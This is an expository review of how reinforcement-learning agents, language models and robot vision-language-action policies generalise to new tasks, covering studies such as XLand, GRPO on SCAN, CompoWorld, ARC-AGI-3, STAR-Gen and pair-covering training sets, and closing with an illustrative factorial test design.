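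They reported percentiles of these normalised scores because an average could hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. For example, a 10th-percentile score of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on about nine-tenths of the test tasks.

The researchers trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by partly imitating the best agent from the previous generation. Throughout training, a filter selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Its 10th-percentile score was 82% and its median was 112%, relative to reference agents that stayed fixed while the new agents improved. Scores could therefore exceed 100%, and the median does not show how close the agent came to the best possible play.

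Removing the task filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. The network had a module that estimated the value of each option in a goal separately, and replacing it with a simpler design lowered the score by about 30%. Part of the agent's success with new combinations therefore came from designing the network around the structure of the goals.

The agent followed its goal, unlike some of León's agents, which ignored their instructions. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then scored almost the same as it did when they also reset its memory, as if a new episode had begun.

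The 95% figure is based on a lenient standard, since a task counts if the agent is rewarded on just one of 900 steps. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks where the agent never scored and concluded that they were impossible even for people. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

One of the hand-written tasks suggests that the agent might have failed at such goals even if they had been possible. The task rewarded the agent when a co-player stood on a certain floor, and the co-player was programmed to follow the agent. The agent only had to lead the co-player there, but it never earned any reward. After about 30 minutes of further training on this task, the agent succeeded consistently.

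The agent also failed when a chasm separated it from its target. It fell in and was trapped. No training world had contained a place that a player could not leave. In another task, it reached a high platform by using a slab as a ramp, although every training world had provided the ramps that players needed. Before that, it had been throwing objects around, which the researchers say could have been a search for a way up or just a habit when it was stuck. It failed tasks that required several ramps.

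### Learning over repeated trials

XLand's successor tests whether an agent can work out information it isn't given at the start. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. These rules vary the dynamics, and they can be hidden from the agent in a given task.

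The agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times in a row. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, which includes the rewards it has earned, and its network weights stay frozen. All the trials make up one episode, so this still meets the formal definition of a zero-shot test. However, the score on the last trial measures how well the agent has learned from the earlier ones. When a rule is hidden, even the best possible agent might have to guess on its first attempt.

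The Adaptive Agents Team reported its agent AdA's first-trial performance separately from its improvement over later trials. With one trial, AdA matched an agent trained only on single trials. Its score improved with more trials, up to 13, on over 80% of the 1,000 test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another.

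XLand-MiniGrid is an open version of XLand that replaces the 3D world with a grid. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules, and the only reward comes at the end of an episode. The agent has to work out the task from the objects it sees and the effects of its actions. XLand-MiniGrid therefore lacks the goal code that made the original XLand a test of understanding new goals.

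*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) trained agents on recordings of other agents learning, then tested them on XLand-MiniGrid. An agent that imitated the recordings had an average score of 0.21 in its last test episode, while three that also learned from the recorded rewards averaged between 0.39 and 0.45. Training used only 1% of the full dataset, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) evaluates exploration, adaptation from limited experience and further training as separate abilities.

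### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model can also be a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. After pretraining the model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for the finished result.

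*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared the two methods on tests of new combinations, using the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning was unstable from the start, so Fu and Liu began with supervised training.

Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers to each question and compares their rewards. With r for an answer's reward, μ for the group's average and σ for its standard deviation, the formula is:

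advantage = (r − μ) ÷ σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With this simple reward, the method can reinforce a correct combination only if the model already produces it sometimes.

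The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right. SCAN is the command-translation test from 2017. In the other benchmarks, the model translates sentences or questions into formal representations.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
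| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

GRPO improved every score, but most of the gains were small. Fu and Liu conclude that it helps more with productivity than with systematicity. This fits the SCAN results but not all the others. For example, Llama gained less on longer GeoQuery outputs (2.7 points), which test productivity, than on the hardest CFQ split (4.0 points), which tests new combinations.

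A further test suggests that GRPO mainly made the models better at choosing among answers they could already produce. Fu and Liu sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if any was correct. On SCAN's longer outputs, Llama succeeded on 23.8% of questions after either supervised training or GRPO. With one answer per question, it scored 11.0% after supervised training and 18.6% after GRPO. After a second version of GRPO, which gave partial credit for correct parts and structure, it scored 23.9% with one answer but only 24.4% with ten.

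Pretraining did not solve SCAN either. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network scored 90.3% on "turn left", higher than either language model. That figure was the best of 180 configurations, so the comparison favours the older network, but one might still have expected much larger models trained on far more text to do better.

### Agents trained on recombined services

Language models can also act as agents that use software. In *CompoWorld* (2026), the AllSpark Team built 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, and combined them into tasks. A typical task links five services, so the agent has to use information from one to act in another. For instance, it might look up a weather forecast, move a calendar event online if snow is likely, and send invitations to the volunteers on a list.

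The services do not interact directly. Changing a calendar event does not affect the email account until the agent sends a message. The services are therefore easier to combine than friction and gravity. The difficulty is carrying the right information from one service to the next.

The team trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 3,000 successful examples and then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. Across eight outside benchmarks, the model's average score rose by 9.17 points. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, its success rate rose from 10.33% to 32.33%. Reinforcement learning contributed only 1.2 points of the average gain, and the team attributes most of the improvement to the supervised examples.

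The team tested whether combining services helped by training one copy of the model on 1,000 examples that each used a single service and another on 1,000 that each combined several. Neither copy received reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before training | Single services | Combined services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 10.33 | 12.83 | 33.33 |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | 10.65 | 9.62 | 17.53 |

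The combined examples were clearly more useful, but they also involved more complex tasks, so the result does not show that recombination itself made them more useful. Single-service tasks of similar length and difficulty would make a fairer comparison.

The outside benchmarks cannot isolate systematicity either, because they differ from the training tasks in many ways. A direct test would withhold particular combinations of services from training. For example, an agent could train on tasks that combine email with calendars and calendars with databases, then be tested on tasks that combine email with databases. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five services from 448, so the team would have plenty of combinations to withhold.

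### Unseen games without stated goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player is not told the rules or the goal. Like AdA, a model has to explore and use what it learns during play. The score depends partly on how few actions the model needs.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both from earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores as high as 99.9% for OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra.

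That score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it retains between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning. The test therefore measures the model together with its memory.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who completed it. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The comparison is demanding because the median excludes people who did not finish the level.

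These results show that a model can learn the rules and goals of unfamiliar games efficiently without changing its weights. But layout, appearance, rules and goals all change together, as in XLand, so the overall score does not distinguish between the kinds of generalisation.

### When nobody knows the training set

Researchers can describe how one ARC game differs from another, but they cannot say how far a game is from the contexts a commercial model was trained on. Deciding whether a test involves interpolation, combinatorial interpolation or extrapolation requires comparing it with those contexts, and outsiders rarely have a complete list of them. Without that list, they also cannot calculate a generalisation gap.

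Even a complete list might not show whether a task is new. One of the ARC games that Astra played is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes many descriptions of mazes, guards and patrols, and perhaps the code of similar games. Whether this game counts as a new combination depends on which of these resemblances matter.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. The SCAN commands and their translations have been public since 2017, so the models Fu and Liu tested may have seen them in pretraining. Their low scores on longer outputs show that any such exposure did not give them a reliable rule. A score of 100% could have come from systematicity, memory or both.

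Newly made tasks reduce this uncertainty because a model cannot have memorised a game that did not exist when it was trained, though it may still know all of the game's parts. Private test sets also prevent later models from training on the games, although testing a commercial model usually means sending the games to the company's servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* distinguishes results from tests that the organisation ran itself on the semi-private sets of the two earlier ARC benchmarks from self-reported results on public sets. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it is still unknown how much the tasks differ from the models' training data.

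To measure how far a test task is from an agent's training, researchers need control over at least part of that training. Training an agent from scratch, as in XLand, lets them check every test game against the training games, but the agent then lacks the broad knowledge that makes language models useful. Researchers can also give two copies of the same pretrained model different additional training, as the AllSpark Team did. Both copies have the same unknown history, so a difference between their scores must come from the added training or from chance. Tests that measure a robot policy's performance relative to a base task similarly use a known change from that task in place of an unknown distance from training.

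Researchers can also invent the material they want the model to combine, as Lake and Baroni did with their artificial languages. A model cannot have seen two invented words paired in pretraining, but the underlying operation may still be familiar. If researchers give an ordinary email program an invented name, a model that learns to use it may only have learned a new name for email.

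## Robot arms: changed images, instructions and movements

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most VLAs build on a model pretrained on images and text, and learn by imitating demonstrations, as the robot policies in Li's tests of negation did. Tests of these VLAs therefore show how policies generalise, but not what reinforcement learning adds. To find that out, researchers have to train the same model with imitation and with reinforcement learning, and test both versions on the same changes.

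### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with the open model OpenVLA. In a simulator, an arm had to pick up an object and place it on or in a receptacle. One version of the model imitated a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm, and stopped improving after about 16,000 demonstrations. The other learned by PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

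The vision tests used new tables, textures and image noise, while the semantics tests used new objects, receptacles and phrasings. The execution tests put the robot or the objects in new starting positions, or moved the object partway through an attempt. Reinforcement learning did about as well as imitation on vision, better on semantics and much better on execution.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern:

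| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 82% | 92% |
| Vision | 74% | 76% |
| Semantics | 60% | 75% |
| Execution | 46% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning has the larger generalisation gap on vision (16 points against 8), even though its test score is slightly higher. *π_RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the VLA π0.5, whose success reinforcement learning raised by 126.7% in training conditions but by only 73.9% in vision tests. Trial and error can take an arm to new positions, but it does not change how the scene looks. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy robust to more visual variety than its training scenes contain.

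The advantage in execution may come from varied experience more than from the reward itself. The planner's demonstrations contained no mistakes, so the imitating policy never learned to recover from one. In one test, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. The policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved through a wider area during training and had learned to retry failed grasps. McCallum's gridworld agents, which learned only by imitation, also generalised better when their recordings included mistakes and corrections. Repeating Liu's experiment with failed grasps and recoveries among the demonstrations would help to separate the effect of varied experience from that of the reward.

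The order of training also matters. When Poyarkov and colleagues continued training the imitating policy with reinforcement learning for a million steps, it succeeded in only 51% of execution tests. A policy that skipped the main imitation stage reached 67% in the same number of steps. A third policy also skipped that stage, but was penalised for departing from the imitating policy's choices, with the penalty shrinking as training went on. It reached 79%, close to the 82% that ordinary reinforcement learning reached in two million steps. Each figure comes from only one or two training runs.

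Both studies used one simulated task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a real arm, where both methods could also use simulated practice. The performance of the policy trained by reinforcement learning fell least with unseen objects and starting poses. The gains from reinforcement learning can also be small. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), it raised success from 70.8% to 73.7% in the simulator used for that training, and from 25.7% to 26.6% on a benchmark with moving objects.

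### STAR-Gen: images, instructions and actions

Liu's headings hide some overlap. A new object counts as semantics, for example, although it also looks different and may need a different grip. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, propose a scheme called STAR-Gen that allows a change to have several labels. It compares an altered task with a base task, such as "put carrot on plate":

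- The change is visual if the initial camera images differ.
- It is semantic if the instruction differs.
- It is behavioural if the right actions differ, meaning that an expert would move the arm differently.

A change can have one, two or all three labels, which makes seven categories. Gao and colleagues divide these into 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint and object position. The seven categories cover every possible change for a policy with these inputs and outputs, but they acknowledge that the choice of axes is subjective.

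The table applies the scheme to the carrot task and adds the kind of variation from Kirk and colleagues' survey.

| Change to "put carrot on plate" | STAR-Gen labels | Survey's kind |
|---|---|---|
| The sink turns red | Visual | Observation |
| Other objects appear nearby | Visual | State |
| "put the orange object on the plate" | Semantic | Observation |
| The carrot is heavier but looks the same | Behavioural | Dynamics |
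| The carrot lies farther from the robot | Visual and behavioural | State |
| "put carrot in sink" | Semantic and behavioural | Reward |
| The instruction names the carrot's colour, and both change to purple | Visual and semantic | Observation |
| A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" | All three | State and reward |

The survey classifies a change by which part of the environment it affects, while STAR-Gen classifies it by what the policy receives and what it has to do. In the survey's scheme, a visual change can be either state or observation variation, and a new instruction is reward variation only if it changes what counts as success. STAR-Gen calls any new wording semantic. Its labels are easier to apply to a robot because they don't require deciding what belongs to the state, but the survey's are more useful for finding which part of the environment caused a failure.

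### What the robots could do

In their first case study, Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs on a real arm: OpenVLA, a smaller related model named MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The models had trained on Bridge V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations, and on 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task. The four base tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, flip a pot upright and put a plate in a sink. Each model attempted the base tasks and 55 altered versions of them five times each, for a total of 885 trials.

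The table pools the three models' results on the 13 axes tested.

| What changed | Labels | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base tasks) | None | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Colour of the plate | Visual | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Height of the work surface | Visual, behavioural | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Extra objects or sink colour | Visual | 69 of 120 | 58% |
| Position of the object | Visual, behavioural | 63 of 120 | 53% |
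| Wording, such as "lift" and "place" for "put" | Semantic | 28 of 60 | 47% |
| Destination | Semantic, behavioural | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Object identified by its colour | Semantic | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Size or shape of the object | Visual, behavioural | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Object identified by its location | Semantic | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| A different object | All three | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| General knowledge or a spelling mistake | Semantic | 9 of 60 | 15% |
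| Camera position | Visual | 8 of 60 | 13% |
| Action, such as rotating the knife | Semantic, behavioural | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The number of labels predicts difficulty poorly. A moved camera has only one label, because the arm should move exactly as before, yet it caused more failures than almost any other change. All three models failed every time at "put the object that is on the counter on the plate", which requires the same movements as the base task, but they succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts at "put carrot in sink", which requires different movements.

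Bridge V2 may explain the last result, because it includes an instruction to put a cup into a similar sink. "Put carrot in sink" may therefore combine an object and a destination that the models had already learned separately. STAR-Gen cannot identify this as a test of systematicity, because it describes how a test differs from the base task, not from everything in the training data. Gao and colleagues considered measuring the size of each change but left this for later work.

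The poor results on the semantic axes are surprising because these models contain language models. The policies could not have done well in the base tasks by ignoring the instruction, because the carrot and knife tasks started from the same scene, as did the pot and plate tasks. A language model fourteen times larger raised the average on semantic axes from 18% to 35%, but not significantly. A larger and more varied set of robot demonstrations helped more clearly with changes that were both visual and behavioural, raising success from 22% to 48%.

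Some axes combine very different tests. The general knowledge axis includes both a misspelled instruction, "put knif on plate", which the models carried out in 9 of 15 attempts, and "put the object that is the same color as a basketball on the plate", which they never did. The models always failed the other spelling test, but that test may contain an error. Its listed instruction is "put plait on plate", although the task was to put the plate in the sink.

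The second case study tested longer tasks on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. These included folding a dress and tightening the cap of a water bottle. Over 390 trials, three models attempted 17 base tasks and 68 versions altered along seven axes. Gao and colleagues scored how much of each task a model completed. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently beat a diffusion policy and a version of π0. It could follow instructions translated into another language, which the other two almost never managed. The two case studies and further tests of model design together cover 14 axes and more than 1,600 trials.

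Gao and colleagues also combined pairs of changes in the carrot and knife tasks. Their version of π0 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with extra objects, 8 of 10 with an orange plate and 7 of 10 with both, so combining the changes did little further harm. *MotionForge* (2026), by contrast, tested VLAs on moving objects and found that policies that coped with a single change often did much worse when the object, the scene and the speed all changed together. Faster objects generally lowered success, while slower ones caused little trouble. Both studies combined conditions that were individually new, so neither tests whether a policy can recombine familiar parts.

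### Which combinations a robot has to practise

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy only on familiar parts and varies which combinations of them it has practised. In the main simulated task, a robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers, then presses one of four buttons, so there are 64 possible instructions. The policy receives each instruction as three codes instead of a sentence and learns by imitating a motion planner. It is much smaller than a VLA and has no language pretraining.

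Each training set included every object, container and button at least once, and the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The error in the table measures how far the policy's predicted movements were from the planner's.

| Training tasks | Error on trained tasks | Error on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.93% |
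| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.29% |

The error on trained tasks was almost identical in all three cases, so it could not have been used to predict that the first policy would fail. As in Hill's lifting test, success here shows only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense.

When only four training tasks cover all the objects, containers and buttons, each object appears with only one container and one button. The policy can then choose the container from the object, without using the rest of the instruction. Training on more tasks breaks these links. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the object-container, object-button and container-button pairs in each unseen instruction had appeared in training. Across training sets of the same size, instructions with more familiar pairs generally had higher success rates.

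This suggests choosing training tasks that cover every pair. There are 16 pairs of each type, or 48 in all, and each task contains three, so no set smaller than 16 tasks can cover them. Sixteen are enough if no pair occurs twice. One way to find such a set is to number everything from 0 to 3, add the object and container numbers, and subtract 4 if the sum is above 3. The result is the number of the button:

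| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | Button 0 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
| Object 1 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 0 |
| Object 2 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 0 | Button 1 |
| Object 3 | Button 3 | Button 0 | Button 1 | Button 2 |

Every row and every column contains each button once, so each object and each container is paired with every button. Statisticians call such a set an orthogonal array and use it to plan experiments with many factors.

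A policy trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When few demonstrations were available, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because it allowed more practice on each task.

However, the 78.2% is no better than the 82.29% from the earlier comparison, where the training set only had to include each individual value. Sixteen randomly chosen tasks already cover about 33 of the 48 pairs on average, so the two kinds of training set differ little at this size. The evidence that pairs matter comes mainly from smaller training sets.

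Even with every pair covered, the object and container together determine the button in the grid above, so a policy could learn that relationship and ignore the button code. The policy's success on unseen tasks shows that it mostly followed the code instead, presumably because doing so is simpler.

### The three-part bound

Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a policy's average error can be in the test than in training. Suppose the error on any example lies between 0 and M. Let p stand for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in the test, with o, c and b for object, container and button. Then:

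gap ≤ M × (A + B + C)

- A = Σ|q(o) − p(o)| is the difference in how often each object occurs.
- B is the average over objects of Σ|q(c, b | o) − p(c, b | o)|, the difference in which containers and buttons accompany an object.
- C is the average difference, for a given instruction, in the situations the robot meets and the actions the planner takes in them.

In the proof, the probability of each example is a product of three factors, one for each term. The training factors are replaced with the test factors one at a time, and each replacement can change the average error by at most M times the corresponding difference. The same argument works starting with the container or the button.

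The pair-covering set shows how the terms behave when the test draws evenly from all 64 tasks. Every object is equally common in training and test, so A = 0. If the same planner supplies all the demonstrations, C = 0 too. For B, each object occurs in training with 4 of the 16 combinations of container and button, each a quarter of the time. In the test, it occurs with all 16 equally often:

B = 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5

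The bound is therefore 1.5M. But an error that always lies between 0 and M cannot rise by more than M, so the bound provides no information here. B would also be 1.5 for any other 16 tasks that used each object four times, however few pairs they covered. The three terms are a useful list of what can go wrong, but the argument for covering pairs depends on the experiments.

### Missing skills or missed instructions

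A policy that fails on a new combination may be unable to perform one of the steps, or it may perform the wrong step. To find out which, Wang and colleagues took a policy trained on four tasks and gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Success on the other 60 tasks rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did substantially worse.

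One demonstration is very little for learning to grasp an object or press a button, so the policy had probably already learned the movements and was choosing the wrong ones. The 54.7% does not measure zero-shot generalisation, because the policy had by then seen every task once. Further training on only the 16 pair-covering tasks showed a similar trend. With 16 or 32 extra demonstrations, these tasks also led to higher success on unseen combinations than randomly chosen tasks did, which is the clearest evidence for choosing tasks by their pairs.

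A small test with human demonstrations is less informative. After training on 9 of 27 combinations, the policy succeeded in 11.67% of attempts at trained tasks and 12.96% of attempts at unseen ones. Because it failed most attempts even at trained tasks, the similar rates are little evidence of generalisation.

### When one step depends on another

Wang and colleagues designed a second task in which the steps depend on each other, unlike the button task, where the right container does not depend on the button. The robot puts one object into a container and then another object into a different container. The instruction names both objects but only the second container, so the robot has to choose a first container that it will not need later.

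The important pairs combine the first object with the second container. In one version of the task, 12 training tasks covered all 12 of these pairs. When the 12 tasks covered only 9, 6 or 4 pairs, success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot put the first object into the forbidden container more often. Having several acceptable containers made the task harder in itself. In a simpler test with one object, leaving the container out of the instruction lowered success from 71% to 50%.

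Robot designers often avoid the problem of new combinations by giving the policy only the instruction for the current step. Term B then drops out of the bound, because the policy never receives the other parts of the instruction. When a program always identified the current step correctly, this design did well on unseen combinations in the button task, even after training on few tasks. In the dependent task, the policy could not learn to avoid the second container, because it had not yet received the instruction identifying that container when it placed the first object. A policy that received the full instruction made this mistake much less often.

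### Combining skills in larger models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step instructions with larger models in *RoboHiMan*. They trained four robot policies on ten simple skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a block into an open drawer, then tested them on tasks that combine several skills. In some tests, a rule-based planner tracked the robot's progress and gave the policy the instruction for its current step. The scores are averages over ordinary scenes and scenes with new colours, lighting or other changes.

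| Policy | Single skills, no planner | Combined skills, no planner | Single skills, planner | Combined skills, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 9.2% | 0% | 59.0% | 28.1% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 10.3% | 0% | 75.9% | 0.4% |
| π0 | 15.3% | 0% | 46.3% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.5% | 0% | 50.2% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these policies cannot compose skills because they scored zero without a planner. The single-skill scores weaken this conclusion. A policy that succeeds at a single skill one time in ten would complete two in a row about once in a hundred attempts, even if combining them added no difficulty.

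The results with a planner are better evidence. π0.5 succeeded at about half of the single skills, so if the attempts were independent, it should complete two skills in a row about a quarter of the time and five about 3% of the time. It never completed a combined task. The planner had already set the order, so the policy must have failed to carry out the steps, probably because each skill leaves the arm and the objects in positions from which the policy has not practised the next one. A new combination of skills would then also involve new states.

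After training on demonstrations of four of the twelve combined tasks, π0 and π0.5 did better on those four but still almost completely failed at the other eight. On a real robot, π0.5 completed 17.5% of combined tasks without a planner and 47.5% with one. But the planner has to be reliable. When Chen and colleagues replaced the rule-based planner with a vision-language model in simulation, RVT-2's success on combined tasks fell from 39.5% to 1.3%, even after the fullest training.

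### The same shortcut in pretrained models

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used almost the same design as Wang's smallest training set to test pretrained VLAs. The simulated robot had to put one of four coloured cubes on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations covered only the four matching pairs, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and the test used the other twelve. A second task added a button and had two colours for each part, and its demonstrations covered two of the eight combinations.

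The table compares ordinary training of the whole model with a method called CRAFT, which Yang and colleagues developed.

| Model | Cube and plate, demonstrated | Cube and plate, new | New, with CRAFT | Cube, plate and button, new | New, with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

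A real robot running an ordinarily trained π0.5 was told to put the blue cube on the green plate. It picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate, where blue cubes went in every demonstration. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models stop relying on the instruction because the image is enough to determine the movement. Pretraining on images and text did not prevent the failure.

Reinforcement learning on the same four instructions might not remove this shortcut, because matching the colours would always earn the full reward, just as going right did in CoinRun.

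Without new demonstrations, CRAFT adds training examples in which matching the colours is wrong. It takes an image from a demonstration, such as a robot holding a blue cube, and changes the instruction to "place it on the green plate". No recording shows the right movement for this combination. CRAFT therefore has the model summarise the current step in a set of numbers, and uses these numbers to predict the movement in a different recording, where a robot places a cube on the green plate. If the summary still indicates the blue plate, the prediction is wrong and training corrects it. Other examples change only a later step, which teaches the model not to alter its current action.

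On a real robot, CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new combinations from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60, while success on demonstrated combinations stayed at 19 of 20. This is still not a clean test of systematicity, because the model had trained on instructions for the new combinations, though not on demonstrations of them. The cube-and-plate demonstrations left out only twelve combinations, which make up the test set, and the changed instructions must come from those same twelve.

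Ordinary training on better-chosen demonstrations might also help. Covering every pair in the cube-and-plate task would require demonstrating all 16 combinations, although Wang and colleagues' small policy needed only about eight in a similar task. In the button task, four of the eight combinations would cover every pair, but Yang and colleagues demonstrated two. Wang and colleagues did not test pretrained VLAs, but they describe this as a natural next step in studying pair coverage.

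## How to build a test that tells the kinds apart

Many of the tests above changed several things at once, so researchers could not tell which change caused a low score. They can avoid this with a crossed, or factorial, design, which tests every combination of the changes they care about. The Fetch gridworld, where an agent has to pick up a named object, is simple enough to illustrate each step of building one.

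### Eight test conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a trained Fetch agent copes with three changes:

- A new layout puts the agent and the objects in an arrangement absent from training. This is state variation.
- A new instruction names a colour and shape that were never the target together in training, such as "fetch a red key". This is reward variation.
- New colours appear on the floor and walls. This is observation variation, provided the objects keep their own colours.

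Each change is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Layout | Instruction | Colours | Success | Drop | Sum of single drops | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0.95 | | | |
| New | Old | Old | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Old | New | Old | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Old | Old | New | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
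| New | New | Old | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| New | Old | New | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Old | New | New | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| New | New | New | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Separately, the new layout lowers performance by 0.05, the new instruction by 0.35 and the new colours by 0.10. Adding the new layout to either of the other changes lowers it by another 0.05, as expected. But the new instruction and new colours together lower it by 0.75, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate drops. The new colours reduce it by 0.10 when the instruction is familiar and by 0.40 when it is new. Perhaps the agent recognises familiar targets against any background but needs a familiar background to work out what a red key looks like.

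A test that made all three changes at once would show only that the success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.15, a generalisation gap of 0.80. Testing each change separately would be better, but it would suggest a success rate of 0.45 with all three together, when the true rate is 0.15.

The researcher also has to make each change without introducing the others. In the standard version of Fetch, one seed determines both the layout and the target, so the agent could memorise which object is rewarded in each room and ignore the mission. Training with several missions in every room prevents this. To change only the instruction, the researcher needs training rooms where a red key is present but is not the target. But the agent then learns from these rooms that picking up a red key is never rewarded. Comparing it with a second agent trained without any red keys would show how much this matters.

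Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, changed one component of a gridworld at a time. They trained agents with three standard algorithms for 250 episodes, then made the change and continued training, so they measured adaptation as well as immediate generalisation. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered better than it did from any other change, while PPO had its worst results. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, DQN's success dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly. These results come from five runs, but they show why a claim that an algorithm is robust should specify which change it is robust to.

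Two changes can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera shows a mirror image. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so neither change shows in its first observations. A test that made each change separately would reveal both.

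### What counts as an extra loss

The 0.30 is extra only in comparison with a rule for how losses combine. The table above assumes that they add. They might instead multiply, so that if one change leaves 90% of the original success and another leaves 80%, both together leave 72%. A third possibility is that only the harder change matters. For the invented agent, these rules predict the following success rates:

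| Rule | Layout and instruction | Layout and colours | Instruction and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Remaining proportions multiply | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Only the harder change matters | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
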